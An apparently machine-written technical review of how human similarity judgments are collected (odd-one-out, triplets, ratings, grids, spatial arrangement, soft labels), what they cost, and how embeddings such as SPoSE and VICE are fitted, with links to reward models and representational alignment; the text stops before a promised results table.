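# Collecting Human Similarity Judgments at Scale: Cost, Reliability and Use in AI Alignment

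## What is collected and why it might matter for AI alignment

A similarity judgment is a person's answer to a question about how alike two or more things are. Psychologists have collected these judgments for decades to study how people organise what they know, and they often use them to build a map on which similar things lie close together. More recently, AI researchers have used them to check whether trained models group things as people do, and to correct models that don't. Mapping a couple of thousand everyday objects can take millions of judgments. It is an open question whether that many are worth the money for AI alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want. Alignment researchers already have a standard way of collecting human judgments, which is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer.

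### Conceptual structure and a map of five things

When people judge which two of three objects belong together, the objects shown determine which part of what they know about each one matters. Given a tomato, milk and a table, people would probably pair the tomato with the milk, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, they may pair the milk with the wine instead, because both are drinks. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and another with a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. The tomato could go with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because a person can throw either one.

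Conceptual structure is the pattern of likeness and difference by which people organise concepts. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour, and their results may partly reflect how they word the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of estimating this structure for the same 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles and amphibians. The first used lists of features that Dutch-speaking Belgian students had written years earlier. In the second, American online workers chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the third, other American workers rated the similarity of every pair on a seven-point scale. Distances in one estimate accounted for between 72 and 96 percent of the variation in another, depending on the pair of methods.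 The methods therefore recovered much the same structure despite differences in language, country and task, although much of the agreement probably reflects the easy distinction between tools and animals.

Many large collections use the odd-one-out task, which shows a person three items and asks which is least like the other two. Picking the odd item means picking the other two as the most similar pair, so each answer yields two triplets, which are comparisons of the form "item i is closer to j than to k". If a person shown a tomato, milk and a table picks the table, then the tomato is closer to the milk than to the table, and the milk is closer to the tomato than to the table. The answer doesn't show whether the table is more similar to the tomato or to the milk.

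An embedding gives each item a list of numbers, which act as coordinates in space, so that similar items lie close together. With two numbers per item, the space is a flat map. The table below shows invented coordinates and the straight-line distance between each pair of items.

| Item | Coordinates | Milk | Wine | Tomato | Table | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | (1, 4) | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
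| Wine | (2, 4) | 1.0 | – | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Tomato | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | – | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Table | (6, 1) | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Chair | (6, 2) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | – |

The predicted odd one out is the item outside the closest pair. For tomato, milk and table, the smallest distance is 2.0, between tomato and milk, so the table is the odd one out. For tomato, milk and wine, it is 1.0, between milk and wine, so the tomato is. The map therefore gives both answers in the example without moving the tomato or the milk. Adding a lipstick, which resembles the tomato in colour and little else, would require another dimension. A third number for each item, standing for redness, could record the resemblance without changing the other two. Embeddings of real data often use dozens of numbers per item.

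Real answers also vary between people and from one trial to the next, so a fitted embedding predicts the probability of each answer. The closer two items lie in the embedding, compared with the other pairs in the question, the more often people should put them together.

Not everyone accepts that similarity behaves like distance. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the main dispute. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected geometric theories because people's similarity judgments depend on context and are not symmetric. People may judge A's similarity to B differently from B's similarity to A, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric model can still match human judgments very well if its dimensions stretch or shrink to suit the context. An embedding is best treated as a useful approximation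 whose accuracy depends on the items and the people judging them.

### Preference labels and reward models

Developers of language models mostly buy preference labels rather than similarity judgments. A preference label is a person's choice of the better of two outputs or behaviours, such as two replies to the same request. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three basic steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would prefer them. Finally, they score the language model's replies with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Developers now combine this method with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning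 on tasks where a program can check the answer, but it remains the main way to fit a model to tastes that nobody can write down as a rule.

Comparison suits this purpose because telling a good reply from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that a label means only that the chosen reply is better than the alternative, not that it is correct. A model can still learn something from the choice even when both replies are wrong.

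To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each item has a positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r, which may be any number, gives the usual form:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the probability of choosing A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability rises to about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, to about 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of 102 and 101. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to other rewards, and the zero point is arbitrary.

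The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each label in the training data, the developer computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the network to make the average penalty small. If the network scores the chosen reply 2 and the rejected reply 1, the penalty is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is about 1.31. The person who supplied the label did not score the replies or explain the choice, so the reward model has to learn what makes one reply better from many such choices.

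### What a similarity judgment might add

Similarity judgments are relevant to that last point. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a home robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee. The owner may want a favourite mug carried low over the table so that it survives a slip. When steam from a meal interferes with the robot's sensors, the owner may want the robot to keep well clear of the table. The owner may also want the mug kept away from a laptop or, if it holds only an espresso, close to the laptop so that the rest of the table stays free. The owner's preferences keep changing, but they depend on the same few features, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop.

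In the simplest case one could write the reward for a path as

r(path) = a × (height above the table) + b × (distance from the laptop)

where the weights a and b depend on the person and the day. A robot that starts with raw sensor data has to discover that these two quantities matter and also find the weights. Suppose the owner prefers a low path that avoids the laptop to a high path that crosses it. The label fits an owner who cares only about height, an owner who cares only about the laptop, and one who cares about both. If the preferred path also happened to begin on the left, the label fits an owner with a taste for the left, and a robot that drew this conclusion would go wrong as soon as the furniture moved. Further labels can rule out the false explanations, but the robot needs enough variety among them to do so.

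A preference label mixes information about what matters to a person with information about how much it matters. Researchers who collect similarity judgments for alignment want to learn only what matters. Bobu and colleagues show a person three paths for a robot carrying a mug and ask which two are most alike. If two paths both stay low and clear of a laptop, the person should pair them even if they look quite different on screen, and the robot can learn to ignore their other differences. An owner who wants the mug low and an owner who wants it high could give the same similarity judgments but opposite preference labels. One set of similarity judgments might therefore serve many people, each of whom would then need to supply only a few preference labels to set the weights.

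Similarity judgments cannot replace preference labels because they don't show which direction is better. A robot trained on them alone could learn that height matters, but not whether to go up or down. For a buyer who already needs preference labels, adding similarity judgments is worthwhile only if they save more labels than the same money would buy, or produce a reward model that holds up better in new situations. The buyer could instead spend the whole budget on preference labels from many people on many tasks. This is a stronger alternative than labels from a single person, because training on them can also teach a system the features those people share.

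Similarity answers are also not perfectly separate from preference answers. Suppose the first and second paths match in height, while the second and third match in distance from the laptop. To say which pair is more alike, a person has to decide which feature matters more, so the answer includes something very like a preference. Some participants in the study reported trouble with this kind of trade-off, and Bobu and colleagues concede that their similarity questions may not be entirely free of preference.

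Similarity judgments can also be used without a reward model, to measure representational alignment, the degree to which a model's internal similarities match people's. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for agreement between the internal representations of any two systems that process information. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) tested 12 embedding models, which compute embeddings of text or images from patterns in their training data. Search engines and recommendation systems use such models to decide which items match. The study asked 115 people 25 questions each, 2,875 in all. Each question showed two pairs of items, each made up of words, pictures or one of each, and asked which pair was more similar. A model agreed with a person when it gave the higher similarity score to the pair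 the person had chosen, and the 12 models agreed with people only part of the time. Such mismatches matter directly for search, because they can make it return the wrong items. The connection to alignment in the wider sense is less direct, although *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system must share people's concepts before it can share their values.

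### The THINGS collection

The THINGS collection is an example of the scale that the odd-one-out task can reach. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues released it with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of the same kinds of object. The researchers chose its 1,854 object concepts to represent the nameable things of American English. They include animals, tools, food, vehicles, body parts and substances such as sand.

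The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. A worker saw three photographs side by side, without names or captions, and clicked the object that seemed the odd one out. The researchers told workers to concentrate on the object but did not say what should make it odd. Each task had 20 such questions, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked. After the researchers removed workers whose answers looked careless, 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people remained. A small share of these were repeats of the same questions, collected to measure reliability.

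The THINGS answers amount to less than half of one percent of the possible questions. With n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 different sets of three, which comes to 10 for the five items on the map above and about 1.06 billion for the 1,854 objects in THINGS. Doubling the number of items multiplies the number of questions by roughly eight. The researchers picked the questions at random, but so that every pair of objects came up about equally often, on average about eight times, each time with some third object. Answers to all the other questions can be predicted only from the embedding.

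The items also differ from the robot's paths and the chatbot's replies. Workers compared photographs of objects, and the collection has no entries for abstract ideas such as honesty or harm. A developer who wanted similarity judgments about those ideas, or about a particular model's outputs, would have to collect new ones.

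## Choosing the question to put to people

The THINGS workers picked an odd one out, but the researchers could also have asked them to rate pairs, mark several matches in a grid of photographs or drag the photographs around a screen. These formats differ in how long an answer takes, how much information it can provide and what tends to go wrong.

A choice among m options gives at most log2(m) bits of information, so a choice between two options gives at most one bit. An answer reaches that maximum only if every option was equally likely beforehand and the worker makes no mistakes, so real answers give less.

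### Rating pairs

In pairwise rating, a worker rates how similar two items are, usually on a scale of five, seven or nine points. An answer on a nine-point scale gives at most 3.2 bits of information. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n items, or 45 pairs for ten items and about 1.7 million for the 1,854 objects in THINGS. If people rate every pair, averaging the ratings gives a complete table of similarities without fitting a model.

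A similarity rating takes three to four seconds when the items are simple. In *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) tested five question formats with Mechanical Turk workers, using coloured symbols like those in charts. With sets of ten symbols, the average rating took 3.3 seconds on a five-point scale and 3.6 seconds on a nine-point scale.

Similarity ratings rely on people being able to put a number on similarity and using the scale in the same way. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives both assumptions as reasons to prefer comparisons among three items. One worker may give a 4 where another gives a 6, and a single worker's use of the scale can drift. Someone who gives a cat and a dog the top score early on has no higher score left for a cat and a lynx later.

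Researchers can reduce the drift by letting people see the whole range before they start. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*, kept every item on the screen throughout and highlighted the two to be rated. Demiralp and colleagues displayed each worker's ratings in a grid and let the worker revise them.

### Comparing three items

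An anchored triplet question shows a worker a reference item and two others, and the worker picks which of the two is more like the reference. Each answer yields one triplet, which carries at most one bit of information. Workers don't have to interpret a scale, and they answer quickly. In the study of chart symbols, each choice took about 2.5 seconds.

The worker has to choose even when the question has no good answer. People asked whether a tomato is more like a lipstick or a tennis ball may split evenly, with half going by colour and half by shape. For this reason, researchers often put the same question to many people. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models with human answers to 2,555 anchored triplets of words. At least 17 people judged each triplet, for a total of more than 43,000 judgments. The size of each majority also shows how much people agreed.

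An odd-one-out question has three possible answers, so the two triplets that each answer gives carry at most log2(3) = 1.58 bits in total. Demiralp's workers took an average of 3.2 seconds per question with sets of ten symbols and 2.4 seconds with sets of sixteen. No item serves as the reference, so the researcher doesn't steer the worker towards any of the three.

The odd-one-out task misses finer differences because participants don't say which of the other two items the odd one resembles more. An anchored triplet with the odd item as its reference would require that comparison. In a set of sixteen symbols that combined four shapes with four colours, the odd-one-out answers grouped the symbols by shape alone, while answers in the other four formats also reflected colour.

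With either format, the researcher has to fit a model to the answers to get a table of similarities, so errors in the model add to errors in the answers.

### Getting several comparisons from one screen

A worker who has already looked at a reference item can compare it with many others with little extra effort. In a grid task, the worker sees a reference and n other items and marks the k most similar. Each marked item is closer to the reference than each unmarked one, which gives k(n − k) triplets. Marking 4 items out of 16 gives 4 × 12 = 48 triplets.

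Workers can also rank their choices. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) showed workers a central photograph surrounded by eight others on a screen. Workers picked the photograph most similar to the central one, then the second most similar. The first choice is judged more similar than seven others and the second more similar than six, so each screen yields 13 triplets. The median screen took 8.3 seconds. The researchers paid about $8 an hour and planned on ten minutes for 50 screens, which works out at 2.7 cents a screen.

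*A Psychophysics Paradigm for the Collection and Analysis of Similarity Judgments* (2022) describes a fuller version in which people rank all eight surrounding items, so each ranking gives 28 comparisons. The design covers 37 items in 222 screens. A session of 111 screens takes about an hour and each person completes ten sessions, so the design suits a detailed study of a few committed people better than casual online work.

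The table compares the formats. The times come from different studies with different items, so only large differences mean much.

| Format | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Triplets | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 | None directly | 3.3 |
| Anchored triplet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Odd one out | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4–3.2 |
| Rank the top 2 of 8 | 56 | 5.8 | 13 | 8.3 |
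| Mark 4 of 16 | 1,820 | 10.8 | 48 | 9.6 |
| Rank all 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 | 28 | About 32 |

Counting triplets overstates the value of larger screens. If a worker ranks A as closest to the reference and B as second closest out of eight items, the answer yields 13 triplets, but six of them follow from the other seven. For example, if A is closer than B, and B is closer than C, then A must be closer than C. The screen has only 8 × 7 = 56 possible answers, so it provides at most about 5.8 bits of information.

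The 13 triplets from one screen can also all be wrong for the same reason, such as the worker misreading the central photograph or happening to think about colour. A researcher who treats them as 13 independent answers will be too confident in the result. Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, point out that researchers commonly make this mistake. Roads and Love avoid it by modelling the whole answer, multiplying the probability of the first choice among eight by the probability of the second among the remaining seven. Researchers who hold back some answers to test an embedding should hold back whole screens, because training on some triplets from a screen can reveal the answers to the others.

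Showing more items per question may still produce better answers, since the extra items help people see which kind of similarity matters. Canal and colleagues asked more than 7,000 workers to rank either two or four photographs of food by similarity to a reference. The rankings of four fitted their embedding more consistently than the rankings of two. In a separate timing test, response times rose modestly up to six ranked items and much faster after that. In simulations with randomly chosen items, though, larger rankings did no better than single triplets (a reference and two items) after adjusting for the number of comparisons in each. The gain from random rankings must therefore come from people answering faster or more consistently.

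### What a grid saves

*Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (Wilber, Kwak and Belongie, 2014) used 100 photographs of food to test grids. (A HIT is a paid task on Mechanical Turk.) Each screen showed one dish beside 4, 8, 12 or 16 others, and workers marked the ones that would taste most like it. Workers earned one cent per screen, however many dishes it showed.

The researchers built a reference embedding from all the answers, then measured the fraction of its comparisons that an embedding built from fewer answers would get wrong. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. The table shows some of the results for $1, which bought 100 screens.

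| Task | Triplets per screen | Median seconds | Hourly wage | Error after $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single triplets | 1 | – | – | 0.477 |
| Mark 1 of 4 | 3 | 3.57 | $10.09 | 0.468 |
| Mark 2 of 8 | 12 | 5.79 | $6.22 | 0.311 |
| Mark 4 of 8 | 16 | 7.65 | $4.71 | 0.273 |
| Mark 4 of 12 | 32 | 8.67 | $4.15 | 0.235 |
| Mark 4 of 16 | 48 | 9.59 | $3.76 | 0.231 |

An embedding from the largest grid cost $0.75, while one of similar quality from single triplets would have cost $5.00. Wilber and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough single triplets from workers, so they drew all the answers from the reference embedding instead. Those answers contain no human error, which favours single triplets, but the reference embedding came from grid answers, which may favour grids.

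The flat price matters more. Workers spent much longer on a large grid for the same one cent, so part of the saving came from lower hourly pay. A single triplet probably takes between 2.5 seconds (the time in Demiralp's study) and 3.6 seconds (the time for Wilber's smallest grid). At equal hourly pay, a screen of 16 should then cost about three or four times as much as a triplet. The saving is still worthwhile, but it falls from nearly sevenfold to roughly twofold.

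Fair pay also affects which grid is best. Marking 4 items in a grid of 12 was almost as accurate as marking 4 in a grid of 16, and took about a tenth less time. Wilber and colleagues advise researchers to use the largest grid on which workers still earn $6 an hour. At one cent a screen, workers would earn less than that on the two most accurate grids.

A triplet from a grid also improves the embedding less than one chosen at random. Workers mark items that resemble many others more often, so those items appear in more triplets. In one comparison, items appeared about 1,785 times on average under both methods, but the standard deviation was 187 with grids and 35.5 with random triplets. Some items' positions are therefore more reliable than others. In simulations with error-free workers, random triplets gave a better embedding than the same number of grid triplets, but grids gave a better embedding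 for the same number of screens.

These results come from pictures that people take in at a glance. Sixteen chatbot replies would take minutes to read, and few workers would remember the first by the time they reached the last. For long texts or videos, workers can probably compare only two or three items at a time in practice.

### Arranging items on a screen

In the spatial arrangement method, the worker drags items around a screen until similar ones lie close together. Moving one item changes its distance from all the others at once, which makes the method fast. It assumes that two dimensions are enough to represent what the worker knows about the items' similarity, and that the worker chooses each distance deliberately. People often make only a rough arrangement, so *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) suggests that it is safer to use only the order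 of the distances.

Verheyen and colleagues compared arrangement with pairwise rating for birds, vegetables, vehicles and sports. People took just over three minutes to arrange the 16 items in a category and just over seven to rate all 120 pairs. The arrangements were less reliable. When the researchers split each group of 24 people in half, compared the two halves' average answers and adjusted for group size, ratings scored 0.96 and arrangements 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

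Matching the reliability of the ratings by arranging would have taken about 84 people instead of 24. Arranging would then have taken 4.4 hours of work against 3.0 for rating, so the faster method would have cost more. At a reliability of 0.80, the two would cost about the same. The number of items also matters. Arranging saved no time with eight items, but with 32 it was three times as fast, and both methods needed the same total hours for equal reliability.

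Arranging items on a flat screen also distorts the answers, because people can easily show only two dimensions. Individual arrangements tended to have many short distances and a few long ones, as points spread over a surface do. The ratings instead had a few close pairs and many distant ones, which fits items that fall into separate groups. Averaging over people reduced the difference, partly because different people may show different dimensions. Asking each person to arrange several smaller subsets did not remove the bias.

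Averaged arrangements still capture overall similarity fairly well. Richie, White and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between arrangements and pairwise ratings for eight categories of words (*The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures*). Each method had a reliability above 0.9, so random error explains only a small part of the disagreement, and the two methods seem to measure somewhat different things.

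### Results from the same items

Demiralp and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of cost and quality. They used six sets of symbols and gave each combination of set and question format to 20 workers, 600 in all. For sets of sixteen symbols, the whole job took on average three minutes by arrangement and paid $0.35, seven and a half minutes by five-point rating and paid $2.00, and 23 minutes by either kind of triplet and paid $3.50.

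Anchored triplets gave the most consistent results from person to person and were the most robust when the researchers removed some of the workers. The researchers recommend them wherever time and money allow. But ratings took a third of the time and agreed with the other formats just as well (the average correlation was 0.89 for both). The researchers also fitted a model to the triplet answers before comparing people, which may have smoothed out some of the differences. For a set small enough to rate in full, ratings seem the better choice. The comparison is less fair to triplets in larger collections, where researchers ask only a small sample of the possible questions.

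Arrangement came last on every measure except speed and cost. Its average correlation with the other formats was 0.77, and only 0.58 for colours. The results for circles of different sizes could be checked against earlier research, which found that perceived size grows more slowly than area, roughly as area to the power of 0.7 to 0.8. The ratings and triplets gave powers between 0.66 and 0.77. Arrangement gave 1.13, which would mean that perceived size grows faster than area.

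Results for faces were more mixed. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* (Li, Malave and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 88 people who judged seven faces in two formats. They rated the similarity of all 21 pairs on a nine-point scale, and they picked the most similar pair from each of the 35 sets of three, which is equivalent to picking the odd one out. Everyone answered every question four times.

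Choices among three were better than ratings for predicting what the same person would say next, but the two formats were about equally good for predicting other people's answers. A researcher who wants to describe one person should therefore prefer choices, while one who wants a group average could use ratings and ask 21 questions instead of 35. The study probably understates how well ratings predict, because the researchers converted them into choices among three before comparing the formats, which discarded the size of the differences between ratings.

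The format can also change which kind of similarity people report. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight tasks to 100 online participants. For photographs of natural objects, tasks based on reaction time mainly captured how things look, and sorting tasks mainly captured what they mean. Choice tasks, which include the odd-one-out task, captured both. The tasks differed less for abstract shapes. The close agreement between formats that Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues found for tools and reptiles may therefore not hold for richer pictures.

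### Class labels that admit uncertainty

Many developers already pay people to say what a picture shows. A hard label names one class, such as "dog", while a soft label spreads probability over several, such as 80 percent dog and 20 percent wolf. Soft labels contain information about similarity, because a picture that might be a wolf probably resembles wolves.

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, worked out how much of this information each kind of label holds. They imagined a central point for each class in the embedding and counted the triplets, or constraints, that the labels imply. For n items spread evenly over k classes, the totals are

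hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

If 1,000 pictures are split evenly into ten classes, a hard label puts each picture closer to its own class than to the other nine, which gives 9,000 constraints. Each class is also closer to its 100 members than to the 900 other pictures, which gives 90,000 constraints per class and 900,000 across the ten classes. The total is 909,000 constraints.

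A soft label ranks all ten classes for one picture, which gives 45 constraints per picture and 45,000 for all 1,000 pictures. Together, the labels also rank the pictures by their closeness to each class. This adds 499,500 constraints for each of the ten classes, bringing the total to 5,040,000.

Soft labels therefore give about 5.5 times as many constraints. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over k classes costs k times as much as a hard one. With ten classes, the price of one hard label then buys 909 constraints from hard labels but only 504 from soft ones. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed cost. With ten or more classes, soft labels give only slightly more than k/2 times as many constraints, so if they cost k times as much, they always give fewer constraints for the same money.

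The study gives no labelling times to support the assumption, but other studies allow a rough check. Wilber's workers took 3.0 seconds to pick one item from a grid of eight, and choosing one class from ten may take about as long. Ten separate ratings at 3.3 seconds each would take 33 seconds, or 11 times as long. But a worker filling in a soft label looks at only one picture, and if it plainly shows a ship, most of the other classes need no thought. Soft labels are the better choice if each takes less than about 17 seconds. Sucholutsky and colleagues advise buyers to run a small pilot to measure the cost and error rate of each kind of label.

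A buyer can also make a soft label by averaging hard ones. If ten people label the same picture and eight say "dog", the soft label is 80 percent dog. This soft label costs as much as ten hard labels, but the labelers don't have to estimate a probability.

The constraint count overstates how much information the labels contain, as the triplet count does for grids. A choice among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so 1,000 hard labels carry at most about 3,300 bits, even though they imply 909,000 constraints.

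Sucholutsky and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and dogs. One set of soft labels averaged about 50 hard labels per picture. For a second set, workers moved ten sliders to show how well each class fitted. For a third, which covered 1,000 pictures, workers gave probabilities for the two most likely classes and ruled out any that were clearly wrong. As a benchmark, the researchers collected 49,500 pairwise ratings of ambiguous pictures, paying workers $12 an hour.

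Softer labels generally matched the ratings better up to a point, beyond which the match got worse, possibly because the softest labels contained more errors. The researchers also softened hard labels automatically by giving every other class the same small probability. This did not improve the match, so the benefit came from what people knew about each picture.

Asking about every class was not worthwhile for training image classifiers either. The researchers filled in most of the labels from the slider answers, keeping the top two, three or four classes, or all ten. On new pictures from the same collection, the prediction error was 0.46 with two classes and 0.76 with all ten. On much less familiar pictures, the error was lowest with four classes (1.47) and highest with ten (1.60). Labels that cover a few likely classes seem both cheaper to collect and better for training than complete ones.

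Even that may be unnecessary for a developer who only wants a better classifier from very little data. With eight training pictures per class, slider labels reduced the error from 2.20 with hard labels to 2.12, and the stronger form of automatic softening, which is free, reduced it to 2.13.

### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A complete table of similarities for up to about 30 items | Pairwise rating, with the whole set in view | People use the scale differently |
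| A quick sketch of a few dozen items | Arrangement, averaged over many people | A flat screen hides dimensions |
| Fine distinctions between similar items | Anchored triplets | Forced choices when neither item fits |
| A broad map of many items, with no fixed reference | Odd one out | Finer differences go unrecorded |
| A large map of pictures on a small budget | Marking or ranking a few items in a grid | Overcounted evidence and low wages |
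| A detailed study of a few people | Ranking eight items, over several sessions | Fatigue |
| Long texts or videos | Anchored triplets or odd one out | Reading or viewing time dominates the cost |
| Borderline cases among known classes | Soft labels covering the few likeliest classes | No record of likeness that the classes miss |

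## Turning the answers into an embedding

An embedding algorithm starts with arbitrary coordinates for every item and moves the points until they fit the answers. It needs a rule that predicts answers from the points' positions, and most rules do this by turning distances into probabilities. As in the training of reward models, the usual penalty for an answer is −log P, where P is the answer's probability given the current points. The algorithm calculates which small movement of each point would reduce the total penalty fastest, makes that movement and repeats until further movements barely reduce the penalty.

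### Rules for triplets

Suppose a person judges that a tomato is more like milk than like wine. Let a be the distance from tomato to milk, and b the distance from tomato to wine. Four common methods use the following rules.

| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Generalised non-metric scaling | penalty = max(0, 1 + a² − b²) |
| Soft ordinal embedding | penalty = max(0, 1 + a − b) |
| Crowd kernel | P = (μ + b²) / (2μ + a² + b²) |
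| Stochastic triplet embedding | P = σ(b² − a²) |

Generalised non-metric scaling and soft ordinal embedding use a loss that is zero when the chosen item is closer by at least a set margin, and that grows as the points fall further short of that margin. Neither method predicts the probability of an answer. The crowd kernel, from *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu and colleagues, 2011), predicts it from the ratio of the squared distances, with a small constant μ to keep the calculation stable. Stochastic triplet embedding uses the difference between the squared distances, which makes it a Bradley-Terry model with the negative squared distance in place of the reward.

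On the invented map in the first section, the tomato is 2.0 from the milk, 2.2 from the wine and 5.1 from the table. The next table gives the penalty for three possible answers, with μ set to zero.

| Answer | Non-metric scaling | Soft ordinal | Crowd kernel | Stochastic triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato closer to milk than to wine | 0 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Tomato closer to wine than to milk | 2 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
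| Tomato closer to table than to milk | 23 | 4.10 | 2.01 | 22 |

The last answer is probably a careless click. Under stochastic triplet embedding, its loss is 17 times that of the mild disagreement about wine, compared with only two and a half times under the crowd kernel. A few careless workers can therefore distort a map more under stochastic triplet embedding. A variant called t-STE reduces this problem by using probabilities that fall off more slowly with distance. On a two-dimensional map, with its usual setting, t-STE is the same as the crowd kernel with μ = 1.

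The map's overall size also affects the two models differently. Doubling every distance leaves the crowd kernel's probabilities unchanged when μ is zero, but it moves those of stochastic triplet embedding closer to 0 or 1. Stochastic triplet embedding will therefore produce a smaller map when people's answers are inconsistent.

All four methods usually assume that items lie in ordinary flat space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) analyses items placed on a sphere instead. Even with unlimited comparisons, a researcher can shift, rotate, reflect or resize a whole flat map without contradicting them, but can only rotate or reflect a map on a sphere of fixed size.

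### SPoSE, the method behind the THINGS embedding

Zheng and colleagues designed SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) for odd-one-out answers. It gives each item a list of non-negative weights, each representing how strongly some property applies to the item. The similarity of two items is their dot product, found by multiplying their weights for each property and adding the results. The weights below are invented.

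| Item | Food and meals | Redness | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Milk | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The dot product is 1.0 for tomato and milk, 0.2 for tomato and table, and 0.1 for milk and table. The table's large furniture weight adds nothing to its dot products, because the other two items have no furniture weight to multiply it by. In a model based on distance, the same weight would place the table farther from both. Zheng and colleagues also tried distances, which predicted answers slightly less well.

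A formula called the softmax turns the three dot products into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each one and divides by the total:

P(tomato and milk) = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.2 + e^0.1) = 2.72 / 5.04 = 0.54

The other two pairs get 0.24 and 0.22. If a worker picks the table as the odd one out, which pairs the tomato with the milk, the penalty is −log 0.54, or 0.62. If the worker picks the tomato instead, the penalty is 1.52.

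Suppose the worker picks the table. The algorithm then raises the dot product of tomato and milk and lowers the other two. With a step size of 0.1, the food weights of the tomato and the milk rise from 1.0 to about 1.04, while the table's falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The probability of the worker's answer rises from 0.54 to 0.57. The milk also gains a redness weight of 0.02, because sharing redness with the tomato would also make the answer more likely. Other answers, in which people don't group milk with red things, should remove this redness weight.

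SPoSE adds a second penalty, λ times the sum of all the weights, which pushes weights towards zero unless the answers support them. This penalty also merges dimensions that duplicate each other. Suppose two dimensions are identical and two similar items each have a weight of 1 on both. The dimensions contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the items' dot product. A single dimension with weights of 1.41 contributes the same amount, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2, but each item's total weight falls from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on squared weights would not have this effect, because each item's sum of squares is about 2 in both cases.

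For the full THINGS collection, Hebart, Contier and colleagues began with 90 dimensions and random weights between 0 and 1. They chose λ by checking how well different values predicted answers left out of the fitting. Afterwards they deleted every dimension on which all 1,854 objects had weights below 0.1.

The result depends somewhat on the random start, so the researchers ran the procedure 72 times. For each dimension in each run, they found the most similar dimension in each of the other 71 runs and averaged the correlations. They kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most reliably, and it had 66 dimensions. This choice favours a typical solution over one produced by an unusual random start, but it doesn't show that the solution is correct.

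### VICE and small datasets

The penalty on total weight shrinks large, well-supported weights along with the small ones. It amounts to assuming that weights become steadily less common as they get larger. In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern in the two most important THINGS dimensions, where most objects had weights near zero and the rest were spread over a wide range.

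VICE is a Bayesian version of SPoSE, so it combines the answers with an explicit prior assumption about which weights are plausible. This assumption, called a spike-and-slab prior, is a mixture of a narrow peak at zero and a broad spread of larger values. VICE keeps the dot products and the softmax, but it estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. For each dimension, it then counts the objects whose weight is above zero with at least 95 percent probability, after correcting for multiple tests, and drops the dimension if there are five or fewer. Fitting stops when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for many passes through the data, such as 500.

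Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the methods on three collections, with 20 random starts each. Reproducibility in the table is the share of dimensions that had a close match in other runs (a correlation above 0.8).

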